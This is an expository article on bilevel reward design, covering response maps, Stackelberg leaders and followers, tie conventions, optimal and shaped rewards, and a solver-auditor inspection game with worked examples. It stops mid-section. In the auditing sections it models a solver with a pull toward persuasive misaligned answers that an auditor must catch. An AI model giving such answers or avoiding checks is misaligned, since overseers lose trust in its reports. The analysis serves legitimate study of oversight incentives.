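# Bilevel optimisation for reward design: choosing rewards when the learners respond to the choice

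## What does it mean to search over rewards when the learner responds?

Bilevel optimisation is the study of optimisation problems that contain another optimisation problem. Designing a reward for a learning system is one example. The designer chooses a reward in the outer problem, and a training procedure turns that reward into behaviour in the inner problem. The designer then judges the reward only by the behaviour it produces, using a standard that need not match the reward.

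### Policies, rewards and learning by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. In each state (a robot's posture, say, or a question from a user), the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to another state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. In most current systems, a neural network with weights θ computes those probabilities, so θ determines how the agent behaves.

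The standard formal frame is the Markov decision process. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

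V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

If a system makes one decision per question, such as whether to answer or abstain, the sum has one term, so the value is the average reward.

Learning means adjusting θ to raise this value. One common family of methods uses the policy gradient. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual estimate, which lets the policy act, adds up the reward that followed each action, and shifts the weights to make actions followed by more reward more probable. The designer's intentions enter the update only as far as the reward expresses them. The agent does not have to think about rewards either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "incentive" only where the training signal locally raises the probability of a behaviour, which is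 all the mathematics requires.

### The problem and its notation

Call one complete setting of rewards and penalties a reward profile, r. Training under r leaves the inner learner with weights θ*(r), and the function that takes r to θ*(r) is the response map. A separate function W, the designer's value, scores the behaviour of a learner with given weights. Agarwal and colleagues write the design problem as

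maximise Φ(r) = W(θ*(r)) over all r in 𝓡,

where 𝓡 is the set of profiles the designer is able to use. Φ(r) is the induced value of the profile. It is easy to confuse the two scores involved here. Training raises the agent reward, which r defines, while the designer wants W to be high, and r does not appear in W at all. The profile affects W only by way of what the learner becomes.

Ordinary optimisation would maximise W(θ) over θ directly, but a designer who could write down weights that behave well would not need a reward. Working through r restricts the designer to behaviours that some profile in 𝓡 produces. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, call the set of attainable pairs of decision and response the inducible region and note that the nesting often leaves it non-convex and disconnected, which makes bilevel problems NP-hard. Evaluating Φ at even a single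 point also takes a whole training run, unless the designer has a very good theory of the learner.

People who tune rewards by hand are already doing an informal outer search. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. All eight teams that described their process had written a reward as a weighted sum of attributes, then changed the weights or attributes by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the same loop (propose a reward, train, evaluate, revise) in systems where a language model writes the rewards. In one run of Eureka, one such system, the language model wrote eight reward functions to train a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the check before training, but the success rates of the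 resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

The bilevel formulation mostly adds bookkeeping to this practice, but it is useful because the designer has to write W down separately from r and list the allowed profiles. This makes it possible to ask whether a given procedure finds the best profile. That question has no clear meaning when the designer simply keeps adjusting until the result looks good.

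### Three tasks and one penalty

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. A system faces three equally common tasks, which it answers correctly with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. It may also abstain. The designer values a right answer at 1, a wrong answer at −1 and an abstention at 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues give the same values to unflagged correct answers, uncaught errors and abstentions in a game between a system that answers and one that checks.

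To the designer, an answer with success probability p is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 on the easy task, 0.2 on the middle one and −0.4 on the hard one. The designer therefore wants the system to answer the easy and middle tasks and abstain on the hard one, for an average of (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.367.

The learner receives 1 for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0.1 for an abstention, and the designer controls only the penalty c. The learner also has a built-in pull of 0.6 towards answering, as if each answer carried a bonus that the designer never put there. Agarwal and colleagues assume a comparable term, on the ground that training on human feedback pushes language models towards plausible wrong answers where they ought to abstain. Suppose for now that training always ends at the behaviour with the highest total, pull included. The learner then answers a task when

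p − c(1 − p) + 0.6 > 0.1, that is, when c < (p + 0.5)/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is 8/7 (about 1.14) for the hard task, 2.75 for the middle task and 14 for the easy one. The whole response map follows.

| Penalty c | Tasks the learner answers | Induced value Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.14 | all three | 0.200 |
| 1.14 to 2.75 | easy and middle | 0.367 |
| 2.75 to 14 | easy only | 0.333 |
| above 14 | none | 0.100 |

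At c = 1 the agent reward equals the designer's value, but the learner still answers every task. Answering the hard task gives it 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.2, which beats the 0.1 for abstaining, and the designer gets 0.200. A penalty of 2 overstates how much the designer minds a wrong answer, but it produces exactly the behaviour the designer wants. Finding the reward that leads to the best results for the designer, even if it differs from the designer's own value, is known as the optimal reward problem. A penalty of 4 is too high. Answering the middle task now gives the learner 0.6 − 1.6 + 0.6 = −0.4, so it abstains there too, and the designer loses some answers worth having.

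Three tasks allow eight possible patterns of answering and abstaining, and the penalty can produce only four of them. No value of c makes this learner answer the hard task and abstain on the easy one. The designer loses nothing here because the best pattern is among the four, but that is not guaranteed in general.

The table also shows the typical shape of Φ when the learner chooses among a few discrete actions: it is flat, with jumps. Moving the penalty from 1 to 1.1 changes the agent's reward but not its behaviour, so the designer sees no improvement and no sign that one is close. At 8/7, Φ jumps by 0.167. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, prove a general version of this for games in which one party commits to a strategy and others respond. The space of strategies divides into regions within which every response stays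 the same. Inside a region the committing party's payoff is linear in its strategy, and at a border it can jump. In the three-task example the payoff is flat within each region because W has no term in c. With thousands of tasks of graded difficulty, each jump would be much smaller and the curve would look nearly smooth, so the visible steps are partly due to the example's small size.

All of these thresholds depend on the pull of 0.6. A designer who knew the pull could easily compute the right range of c. The designers in Agarwal and colleagues' setting have to search because they observe only noisy samples of the resulting behaviour, not the learners' tendencies or the response map.

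### Leaders and followers

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this structure in the 1930s. In his model of a market, one firm, the leader, announces its output first, and a rival, the follower, then chooses its own. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), in *Bilevel Programming Problems*, solve the case of two firms with equal costs and a price that falls as their combined output rises.

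For example, suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total output of both firms. If the leader produces x, the follower's best output is (12 − x)/2. A leader who takes that response into account chooses x = 6, the follower produces 3, and the leader earns 6 × 3 = 18. If the leader instead treats the follower's output as fixed at 3, it chooses 4.5 and expects to earn 20.25. But the follower responds to the lower output by raising its own to 3.75, so the leader earns only about 16.9.

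In reward design, the designer is the leader, the reward profile is the leader's move and the learner is the follower. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues set out the reinforcement-learning version in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024). A leader configures the followers' decision processes, including their rewards, and each follower then finds its best policy. Their examples include a government that sets tax rates while households decide how much to work and consume. Wei and colleagues study a leader who makes side payments to several followers at once, on top of their existing rewards. The leader must subtract the cost of these payments from the benefit.

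The analogy is imperfect because the textbook leader, as Pujara and Sinha describe it, usually knows all the follower's possible strategies, and a reward designer rarely does. A learner is also simpler than a rival firm in one respect. Ordinary training adapts it to the current reward, and it does not act strategically to get a better reward later. This matches the short-sighted followers that Personnat and colleagues assume.

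### Ties

If the penalty is exactly 8/7, answering the hard task brings the learner 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.1, the same as abstaining. Answering, abstaining and any random mixture of the two are therefore all best responses, but they lead to very different outcomes for the designer. Φ(8/7) could be 0.200, 0.367 or anything between. Because θ*(r) is no longer a single behaviour, W(θ*(r)) has no definite value.

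*A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) gives an even smaller example. A leader picks x to minimise x² + y², and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. At x = 0 the follower's objective is zero for every y, so the leader's score could be anything from 0 to 1. Pujara and Sinha put quotation marks around "min" in their general statement of the bilevel problem for this reason. Ties are not unusual in reinforcement learning either, since a Markov decision process can have more than one optimal policy, as Wei and colleagues point out.

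To define the problem one has to fix what happens at a tie. Let S(r) be the set of all best responses to r. The optimistic convention gives the designer the best of them and the pessimistic convention gives the worst:

Φ_opt(r) = max of W(θ) over θ in S(r)

Φ_pess(r) = min of W(θ) over θ in S(r)

Game theorists call the resulting solutions strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria. In the example, Φ_opt(8/7) = 0.367 and Φ_pess(8/7) = 0.200. The choice between optimism and pessimism can change the recommended move as well as the score. Som and colleagues draw a small game in which the follower is indifferent after either of the leader's two moves, and an optimistic leader should play a different move from a pessimistic one.

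Most research adopts the optimistic convention, largely because it is easier to compute. Under suitable convexity conditions, it reduces to a single-level problem, whereas Pujara and Sinha describe the pessimistic version as effectively a three-level problem. Wei and colleagues' method also solves the optimistic problem. They justify this by assuming that followers are willing to adopt policies that help the leader. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) recommends the pessimistic version for a risk-averse leader who can't count on cooperation, and notes that it has received less attention.

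Which of two equally rewarded behaviours a neural network learns presumably depends on its starting weights and on chance. The network has no intention of helping or harming the designer, so the pessimistic value is a sensible safeguard, but there is little reason to rely on the optimistic value.

In the three-task example, how the learner breaks ties matters very little in practice, because the designer can raise c from 8/7 to 1.2 and collect 0.367 without relying on the learner to break ties in its favour. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, cite a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir that covers finite games. For almost all payoffs, a leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value by shifting its strategy slightly, even if the follower breaks ties against it.

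The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic conventions matters when the optimum is pushed to the border. Suppose we subtract 0.01 per unit of c from the designer's value, similar to Wei and colleagues' payment costs. The designer now wants the smallest penalty that still stops answers on the hard task. Under the optimistic convention, that is c = 8/7, with a net value of 0.355. Under the pessimistic convention, there is no best penalty, because the net value keeps improving as c approaches 8/7 from above but drops to 0.189 at 8/7 itself. Pujara and Sinha's existence theorem for the pessimistic problem excludes this kind of failure by assuming a continuity condition on the follower's set of best responses, which the optimistic theorem does not need.

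Bulinski and colleagues show that such knife-edge optima are common. They draw the leader's payoffs at random and prove that, with probability one, the best commitment is unique and is either a single action or a randomised strategy at which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They also warn against moving only slightly away from the edge, because a follower that optimises imperfectly may still choose the damaging response. Their theorem concerns finite games, not training runs, but the learners available to reward designers all optimise imperfectly. In the example, it would therefore be odd to stop at c = 1.15 when c = 2 is available.

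Another option is to change the learner so that ties can't occur. Thoma and colleagues add the policy's entropy, weighted by λ, to the learner's objective, which rewards it for keeping its choices random. The learner then has exactly one best policy, which varies smoothly with the reward. For a choice between answering and abstaining, the probability of answering becomes 1/(1 + exp(−g/λ)), where g is the learner's gain from answering over abstaining. With λ = 0.1, the learner in the example answers the hard task 73% of the time at c = 1 and half the time at c = 8/7, and Φ rises gradually from 0.245 to 0.283 instead of jumping. This gives the designer a slope to follow but makes the learner somewhat different. Thoma and colleagues cite results that the difference vanishes as λ shrinks to zero, though the slope then steepens back into a jump.

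### Learners that have not finished learning

So far θ*(r) has meant the learner's best response, but real training may never reach it. Gupta and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which θ(r) is whatever a given learning algorithm outputs. They assume only that the algorithm settles at a fixed point, which may be worse than the best policy. This matters because *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* warns that accepting merely local optima at the lower level generally changes the solution of the whole problem.

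Agarwal and colleagues' procedure holds each profile for a set number T of training steps, scores the learners, and moves on, again without waiting for a fixed point. The designer therefore measures the value after T steps, which can rank profiles differently from the value after complete learning.

In the three-task example, suppose the learner starts out answering every task with probability 0.9, and each training step shifts the log-odds of answering by a tenth of the learner's gain from answering over abstaining. With complete learning, a penalty of c = 1.2 scores better than c = 4, at 0.367 against 0.333. After 50 steps it scores worse, at 0.220 against 0.347. At c = 1.2, the learner's reward for answering the hard task is only 0.04 lower than for abstaining, so training barely changes its behaviour there, and after 50 steps it still answers that task 88% of the time. The lower penalty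 needs roughly 900 steps to overtake the higher one. A designer who scores penalties at step 50 is therefore rewarding fast learning as well as good final behaviour, perhaps without meaning to.

The score depends on where the learner starts as well as on the number of steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists among the ordinary design choices whether to train a policy from scratch for each new reward or continue from an earlier policy (a warm start). When the learner trains for 50 steps at c = 4 and then 50 steps at c = 1.2, it scores 0.365, because it has already stopped answering the hard task before the second stage and quickly recovers the middle one. From the original start, 50 steps at c = 1.2 gave a score of only 0.220. Under a warm start, Φ therefore depends on the earlier profiles as well as on r.

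There is evidence that the choice of learner affects hand-made rewards too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth et al. (2023) confirmed in computational experiments that people can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings, and they found signs of the same overfitting when they observed expert practitioners. If a reward performs best with a particular algorithm, training budget and starting point, that result is evidence only about that combination. Changing any of the three gives the designer a new response map to search.

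## Why would a designer reward something other than what the designer values?

In the three-task example, the designer counts a wrong answer as −1 but gets the best behaviour from a penalty of 2, because the learner has a pull towards answering. The best agent reward can differ from the designer's value for other reasons, and a general account of them grew out of the question of why animals find food, play and exploration rewarding in themselves when natural selection depends on how many descendants they leave. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which built-in rewards would make a learning agent most successful by some outside measure, and formulated this as an optimisation problem.

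### The optimal reward problem

Take an agent with a fixed learning algorithm and fixed limits on what it can observe and remember. Draw an environment at random from those the agent might face, give the agent a reward r, and let it learn there for its whole lifetime. The result is a history H, the full record of what the agent observed and did. A fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward is

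r* = the r in 𝓡 that maximises E[F(H)],

where the average runs over environments and over chance events within each lifetime. In the terms of reward design, F is the designer's value and E[F(H)] is the induced value Φ(r). F scores the entire history, including the mistakes that the agent makes while learning, so fast learning counts as well as good final behaviour.

The set 𝓡 normally includes a fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for exactly the events that raise fitness. The optimal reward is the best member of 𝓡, so it can't do worse than the fitness-based reward. Whether it does better is an empirical question.

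Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers. One corner has food and another has water. Their locations stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps but vary between lifetimes. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step and adds one unit of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each state.

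A reward in this experiment consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through 3,240 such rewards, simulating lifetimes under each and averaging the fitness. They also tried several learning rates and exploration rates with every reward and kept the best result, so a reward could not lose merely because the learner's settings suited a different one. The winner was:

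| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. The difference of 0.04 between its two entries works as a penalty for thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward included a thirst penalty within a narrow range around 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent ate too rarely.

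A good enough learner would discover for itself that drinking makes eating possible. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) concede in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that, in a similar experiment with boxes of food, a simple fitness-based reward would also have led their agent to the best policy, given enough time in an unchanging world. The searched reward helped because the agent's lifetime was too short to learn that policy from the fitness-based reward.

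### Why only limited agents benefit

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, made the general claim that a reward that differs from what the designer values helps because it compensates for an agent's limits, and that the right reward depends on what those limits are.

If an agent has no limits, the designer gains nothing by rewarding something other than what the designer values. Such an agent can carry out any rule for choosing actions from its history, and it always finds the rule with the highest expected reward. Let V* be the highest expected value to the designer that any rule achieves. If the agent's reward equals the designer's value, the agent attains V*, even if several rules tie, because rules that tie for the agent also tie for the designer. A different reward cannot improve on this, because no rule is worth more than V*. Sorg and colleagues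 conjectured this result in 2010, and *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) states it outright for the same reason. The argument concerns a single agent; with several learners, the reward given to one also changes the conditions that the others face.

Once the agent falls short of V*, another reward may do better. The three-task learner shows this even without its pull towards answering, when short training is its only limit. If learning finishes, c = 1 gives the ideal 0.367 and c = 2 gives only 0.333. If training stops after 50 steps, with the same starting point and step size as before, the penalty of 1 scores 0.293 and the exaggerated penalty of 2 scores 0.351. The heavier penalty quickly stops most answers on the hard task, while the learner is slower to give up the middle one. By about step 90, the penalty of 1 has overtaken the penalty of 2.

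Poor information can have a much larger effect. In an experiment from Singh and colleagues' 2010 article, an agent looks for worms on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. After the agent eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, which the agent can see only when it is on the same square. The agent plans using a model that treats its current observation as a complete description of the world, so the model keeps predicting food where the agent once found some. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.51. The agent ate 408.70 with the best reward, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions it had not recently taken from its current position.

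The reward did not fully make up for the missing information. Sorg and colleagues ran the same kind of agent for 200,000 steps and compared it with one that kept track of which corridors it had already checked. The agent using the reward found by search got 0.0745 worms per step, while the agent with the better memory got 0.1153.

To see how the benefit varies with the limit, Sorg and colleagues let the agent see the worm from anywhere but limited its planning to a fixed depth, from 0 to 9 steps ahead. Food can be up to 8 steps away, so an agent that plans fewer steps sometimes finds no reward within reach and chooses at random. They searched separately at each depth for the best mix of the eating and recency rewards, then tested it over 200 trials. At depth 0 no reward made any difference, because the agent did not plan at all. At depth 8 and above, the reward for eating was already optimal.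 The searched reward helped greatly at the depths in between, where the agent could plan but not always far enough to reach food. In some cases it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

The best reward may even reverse the designer's preferences. In a grid world from Sorg's thesis, the designer values eating a worm at 0.04 and eating a fish at 1. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward was high for worms and strongly negative for fish, because the agent would have learned to fish too late to benefit. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. When the reward was the designer's own values plus the best constant Sorg found in a search, switching to fishing became worthwhile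 only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers had long added bonuses to rewards to speed up learning, with mixed results. Sorg recounts the case of a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for riding towards its goal. It had no matching penalty for riding away, and it learned to go round in circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a family of bonuses that avoids this problem. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

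F(s, s′) = γh(s′) − h(s),

where the potential h is any bounded function that assigns a number to each state, such as a higher number nearer the goal. (F here is the bonus, not the fitness function.) Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = γᵀh(s_T) − h(s₀).

The sum telescopes: γh(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γh(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. Because γ is below 1 and h is bounded, γᵀh(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves only −h(s₀). Every policy π that starts from s₀ therefore has the new value

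V′(π) = V(π) − h(s₀).

All policies lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. In the bicycle example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is 0 at the start and 5 at a point nearer the goal. Riding to that point earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Riding straight back earns 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 one step later, which is discounted to 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, so the round trip earns nothing.

Conversely, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a bonus on transitions must take this form, apart from rescaling or shifting the reward as a whole, if it is to preserve the best policies whatever the environment's dynamics and rewards. The guarantee holds only if the final term disappears. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that training very often cuts experience into episodes of finite length. The final term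 then depends on where the agent stops, so the bonus can change the best policy. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the same bias.

Reward search deliberately gives up this guarantee. The agent that couldn't see the worm already computes the best plan for its faulty model. A potential-based bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of actions doesn't change and the agent stays stuck. The recency reward works because it changes the ranking. Singh and colleagues argue that preserving the optimal policy does little for an agent that can't reach it.

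They also argue that the influence of shaping fades too soon in some cases. Giving a Q-learner a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing its starting estimates, which later experience gradually overwrites. In one version of their experiment with boxes, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards favoured opening them anyway, so the agent had already learned to open them when food appeared. A shaping bonus would have helped only if its effect had lasted until then.

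Some methods try to keep the optimal policy while allowing a wider choice of bonuses. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes PIES, which reduces the bonus to zero during training. This suits an agent that needs help only at the start, but the foraging agent would get stuck again once the bonus was gone. Other methods convert an arbitrary bonus into a potential-based one, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a later paper found that one such conversion can alter the optimal policy.

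Without the guarantee, a bonus can do harm, as the bicycle example shows. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that when a language model writes the reward, a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes or make the agent put off finishing. The outer search can catch such failures only by training the learner and measuring the result against the designer's value, which must itself be correct.

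### Counting the cost of the search

The results so far leave out the cost of finding the reward. Simulating thousands of rewards takes computing time that the designer could have spent on a better planner. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish two claims. Weak mitigation means that some reward exists under which the agent does better than under the designer's own. Strong mitigation means that the agent does better even when the reward search has to share its computing budget. For a limit of τ on computing time per decision, strong mitigation requires

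best value from planning plus reward search within τ > best value from planning alone within τ.

Bratman and colleagues built agents that adjust their own rewards while acting. One version used a bandit method to choose among 125 rewards, and another used PGRD, which follows the gradient of the designer's value. They tested both in a foraging world on a 5 × 3 grid, with planners that looked between 3 and 11 steps ahead. Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallow planner with reward search beat a deeper ordinary planner that took the same time. With more time per decision, the ordinary planner did better, and at depth 11 it acted optimally.

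Some of the gain in this comparison may have come from extra information, because the searched rewards could include the distance to the best food and the designer's reward did not. But the result also held in a larger grid world without the distance feature. There, a different planner with an accurate model did better with searched rewards when it had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agent had to learn its model, searched rewards did better at every setting tried, partly because they encouraged exploration.

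Othello is a harder test, with about 10²⁸ positions on the full board. The agents played 30,000 games per trial against a fixed computer opponent. At the deepest setting, reward search nearly doubled the time per move, but it still performed better when Bratman and colleagues compared agents with equal computing time. In a taxi-driving task, however, the bandit version did poorly because no single reward in its set was much use in every state.

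### Why not improve the learner?

If a separate reward only makes up for a learner's limits, it seems more sensible to remove the limits than to change the reward. Singh and colleagues quote a related warning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook that designers should use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. They accept this as good advice for people who write hints into rewards by hand, but reply that an extensive search can find rewards that contain useful prior knowledge.

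The objection is correct in some of these experiments. In the food-and-water world, rewarding only eating did very badly, while adding a small negative reward at all other times did much better. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the learner's estimates start near zero. When every familiar action brings a loss, untried actions look better, so the agent explores. The designer could have got much the same effect by raising the learner's initial estimates. Bratman and colleagues' crossover also supports the objection, since deeper planning was the better choice whenever there was enough time for it.

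In other cases the agent would have been harder to improve. Sorg and colleagues put an agent in a grid with a dark room at its centre, where it couldn't tell one square from another. The agent already planned to unlimited depth, so more planning would not have helped. When rewarded only for eating, it repeatedly entered the room and came out on the same side, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward penalised places where the agent's model made errors. With that reward, the agent took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. The designer doesn't object to the dark room itself, and an agent that remembered its route would not need the penalty. But building that agent means replacing its model of the world, while adding the penalty means changing only the reward.

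Sorg and colleagues also compared the two remedies on Acrobot, a standard task in which an agent swings up a two-jointed arm. They varied how finely the learner divided the arm's positions and speeds. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than choosing a better resolution did. Finer resolution does not always help on this task, because it makes the learner generalise less, so the designer would have had to search for the right learner as well.

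A reward that compensates for a limit can carry over to other environments if the agent stays the same. With the reward from the dark room, the agent got 0.0782 worms per step in a different grid, where a fan blew it off course. It got 0.0806 with the best reward found for that grid and 0.0335 with a reward only for eating. Changing the agent is riskier. In Sorg's fishing world, when the agent took random actions more often, fishing became harder to learn, and the best reward favoured worms at longer lifetimes than before.

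## How does a reward profile act on learners that watch each other?

In the experiments described so far, the reward changed the behaviour of one agent. Agarwal and colleagues study a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides which answers to check. Both learn at the same time. The auditor earns more when the solver makes mistakes, and the solver loses more when the auditor checks often. A reward that changes how one agent behaves therefore also changes which behaviour earns the other more.

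### The economics of crime

The analogy behind the game comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, write the offender's expected payoff as

s(g − cp),

where s is the probability of committing the crime, g the gain, c the chance of detection and p the punishment. If the bracket is negative, the offender does best with s = 0. A crime with a gain of 5 and a punishment of 6 pays unless the chance of detection exceeds 5/6, or 83%. With a punishment of 25, a 20% chance is enough to deter it. A heavier punishment can thus make up for less policing.

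That conclusion depends on c being fixed, although police officers also respond to incentives. Becker and George Stigler examined enforcers' incentives in a 1974 article. Agarwal and colleagues go further by making the auditor a second learner, whose rate of checking depends on its own rewards and on how often it finds something.

### Two margins

Take a single question. Let p_align be the probability that the solver's response is aligned, for example an honest attempt rather than a persuasive wrong answer. Let p_audit be the probability that the auditor checks it, and suppose for now that a check always reveals the truth. The reward profile has five entries:

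- r_A, the solver's reward for a response that passes a check or that nobody checks
- r_M, the solver's lower reward for a response that a check finds misaligned
- r_catch, the auditor's reward for catching a misaligned response
- r_fp, the auditor's penalty for checking an aligned response (a false positive)
- r_audit, the auditor's cost for any check

The solver also has a built-in pull towards misaligned responses, written Ω. An aligned response earns r_A, checked or not. A misaligned one earns r_M if the auditor checks it and r_A if not, plus Ω, which averages r_A − p_audit(r_A − r_M) + Ω. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the solver's gain from alignment:

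I₁ = p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

This is Becker's bracket with the sign reversed. Ω corresponds to the gain from the offence, and the penalty gap r_A − r_M corresponds to the punishment. When I₁ is positive, training makes aligned responses more probable.

An auditor that doesn't check earns nothing. A check costs r_audit, brings in r_catch with probability 1 − p_align and costs a further r_fp with probability p_align. The auditor's gain from checking is therefore

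I₂ = r_catch − r_audit − p_align(r_catch + r_fp).

Each agent's margin depends on the other agent's behaviour and not on its own. At a mixed equilibrium both margins are zero, so neither agent gains by changing its probabilities:

p_align* = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit* = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

The auditor's rewards determine how often the solver is aligned, and the solver's rewards determine how often the auditor checks.

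Suppose r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.1, r_fp = 0.5, Ω = 0.5 and the penalty gap is 2. The solver is then aligned 0.9/1.5 = 60% of the time, and the auditor checks 0.5/2 = 25% of responses. The table below changes one entry at a time. Its last column again scores an unchecked correct answer as 1 and an uncaught error as −1. It also uses Agarwal and colleagues' values of 0.5 for a caught error and −0.3 for a false positive.

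| Rewards | Aligned | Checked | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 25% | 0.155 |
| Penalty gap raised to 4 | 60% | 12.5% | 0.178 |
| r_catch raised to 2 | 76% | 25% | 0.363 |
| r_fp lowered to 0 | 90% | 25% | 0.545 |

Doubling the solver's penalty does not improve alignment. The designer gains slightly, but only because at 60% alignment these checks do more harm through false positives than good by preventing errors. Doubling the reward for catches works much better, and removing the auditor's penalty for false positives works better still. The designer dislikes false positives, but penalising the auditor for them makes checking less attractive, so the solver settles at a lower rate of alignment.

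### The paradox of penalties

Agarwal and colleagues study a kind of contest that game theorists call an inspection game, and they do not claim its equilibrium as their own discovery. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to its odd consequence, which is that a change in one player's payoffs alters the other player's equilibrium behaviour if the game has no equilibrium in which both sides act predictably. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compares a driver deciding whether to speed with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Police react to what drivers do, but the weather doesn't react to umbrellas, so analysing speeding as if the police were weather gives the wrong answer. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applies the argument to criminals and police.

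In the example, a larger penalty at first makes the solver more aligned. The auditor then finds fewer errors, so it checks less, and misaligned responses become worthwhile again. At the new equilibrium, the solver is aligned as often as it was before the increase, and the auditor checks half as often.

The paradox depends on the designer keeping the auditor's rewards fixed. Suppose instead that the designer always sets r_catch to half the penalty gap. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 then also doubles r_catch from 1 to 2, and the equilibrium moves to 76% alignment with 12.5% of responses checked. A designer who controls all five entries has no reason to change only the penalty.

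The outcome also depends on whether one side can commit in advance. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version in which the inspector moves first, as a Stackelberg leader, and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. In the solver-auditor game, an auditor that could commit would get the most reward by checking just under 25% of responses, because the solver would then misbehave every time and every check would be rewarded. Ordinary training lets neither agent commit, but the example shows a weakness of rewarding an auditor only for what it catches.

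Extra auditors don't remove the paradox either. Suppose three auditors decide independently, one check is enough to expose an error, and each auditor earns the same rewards as before. The solver's margin is zero when there is a 25% chance that at least one auditor checks a response. Each auditor therefore checks only 9.1% of responses, and alignment stays at 60%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest crediting auditors for informative complaints, and warn that several auditors may free-ride, duplicate work or copy one another's false alarms.

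### What people do in inspection games

Rauhut and Junker tested the predictions with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief could gain 5 by stealing money from the other thief, who lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 to check one of the thieves and earned 10 for discovering a theft. The punishment was 6 in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. The first experiment began with the low punishment and the second with the high one.

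The equilibrium rate of theft is the inspector's cost divided by the reward, 5/10, and does not depend on the punishment. The solver-auditor formula gives the same result when r_fp is zero. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

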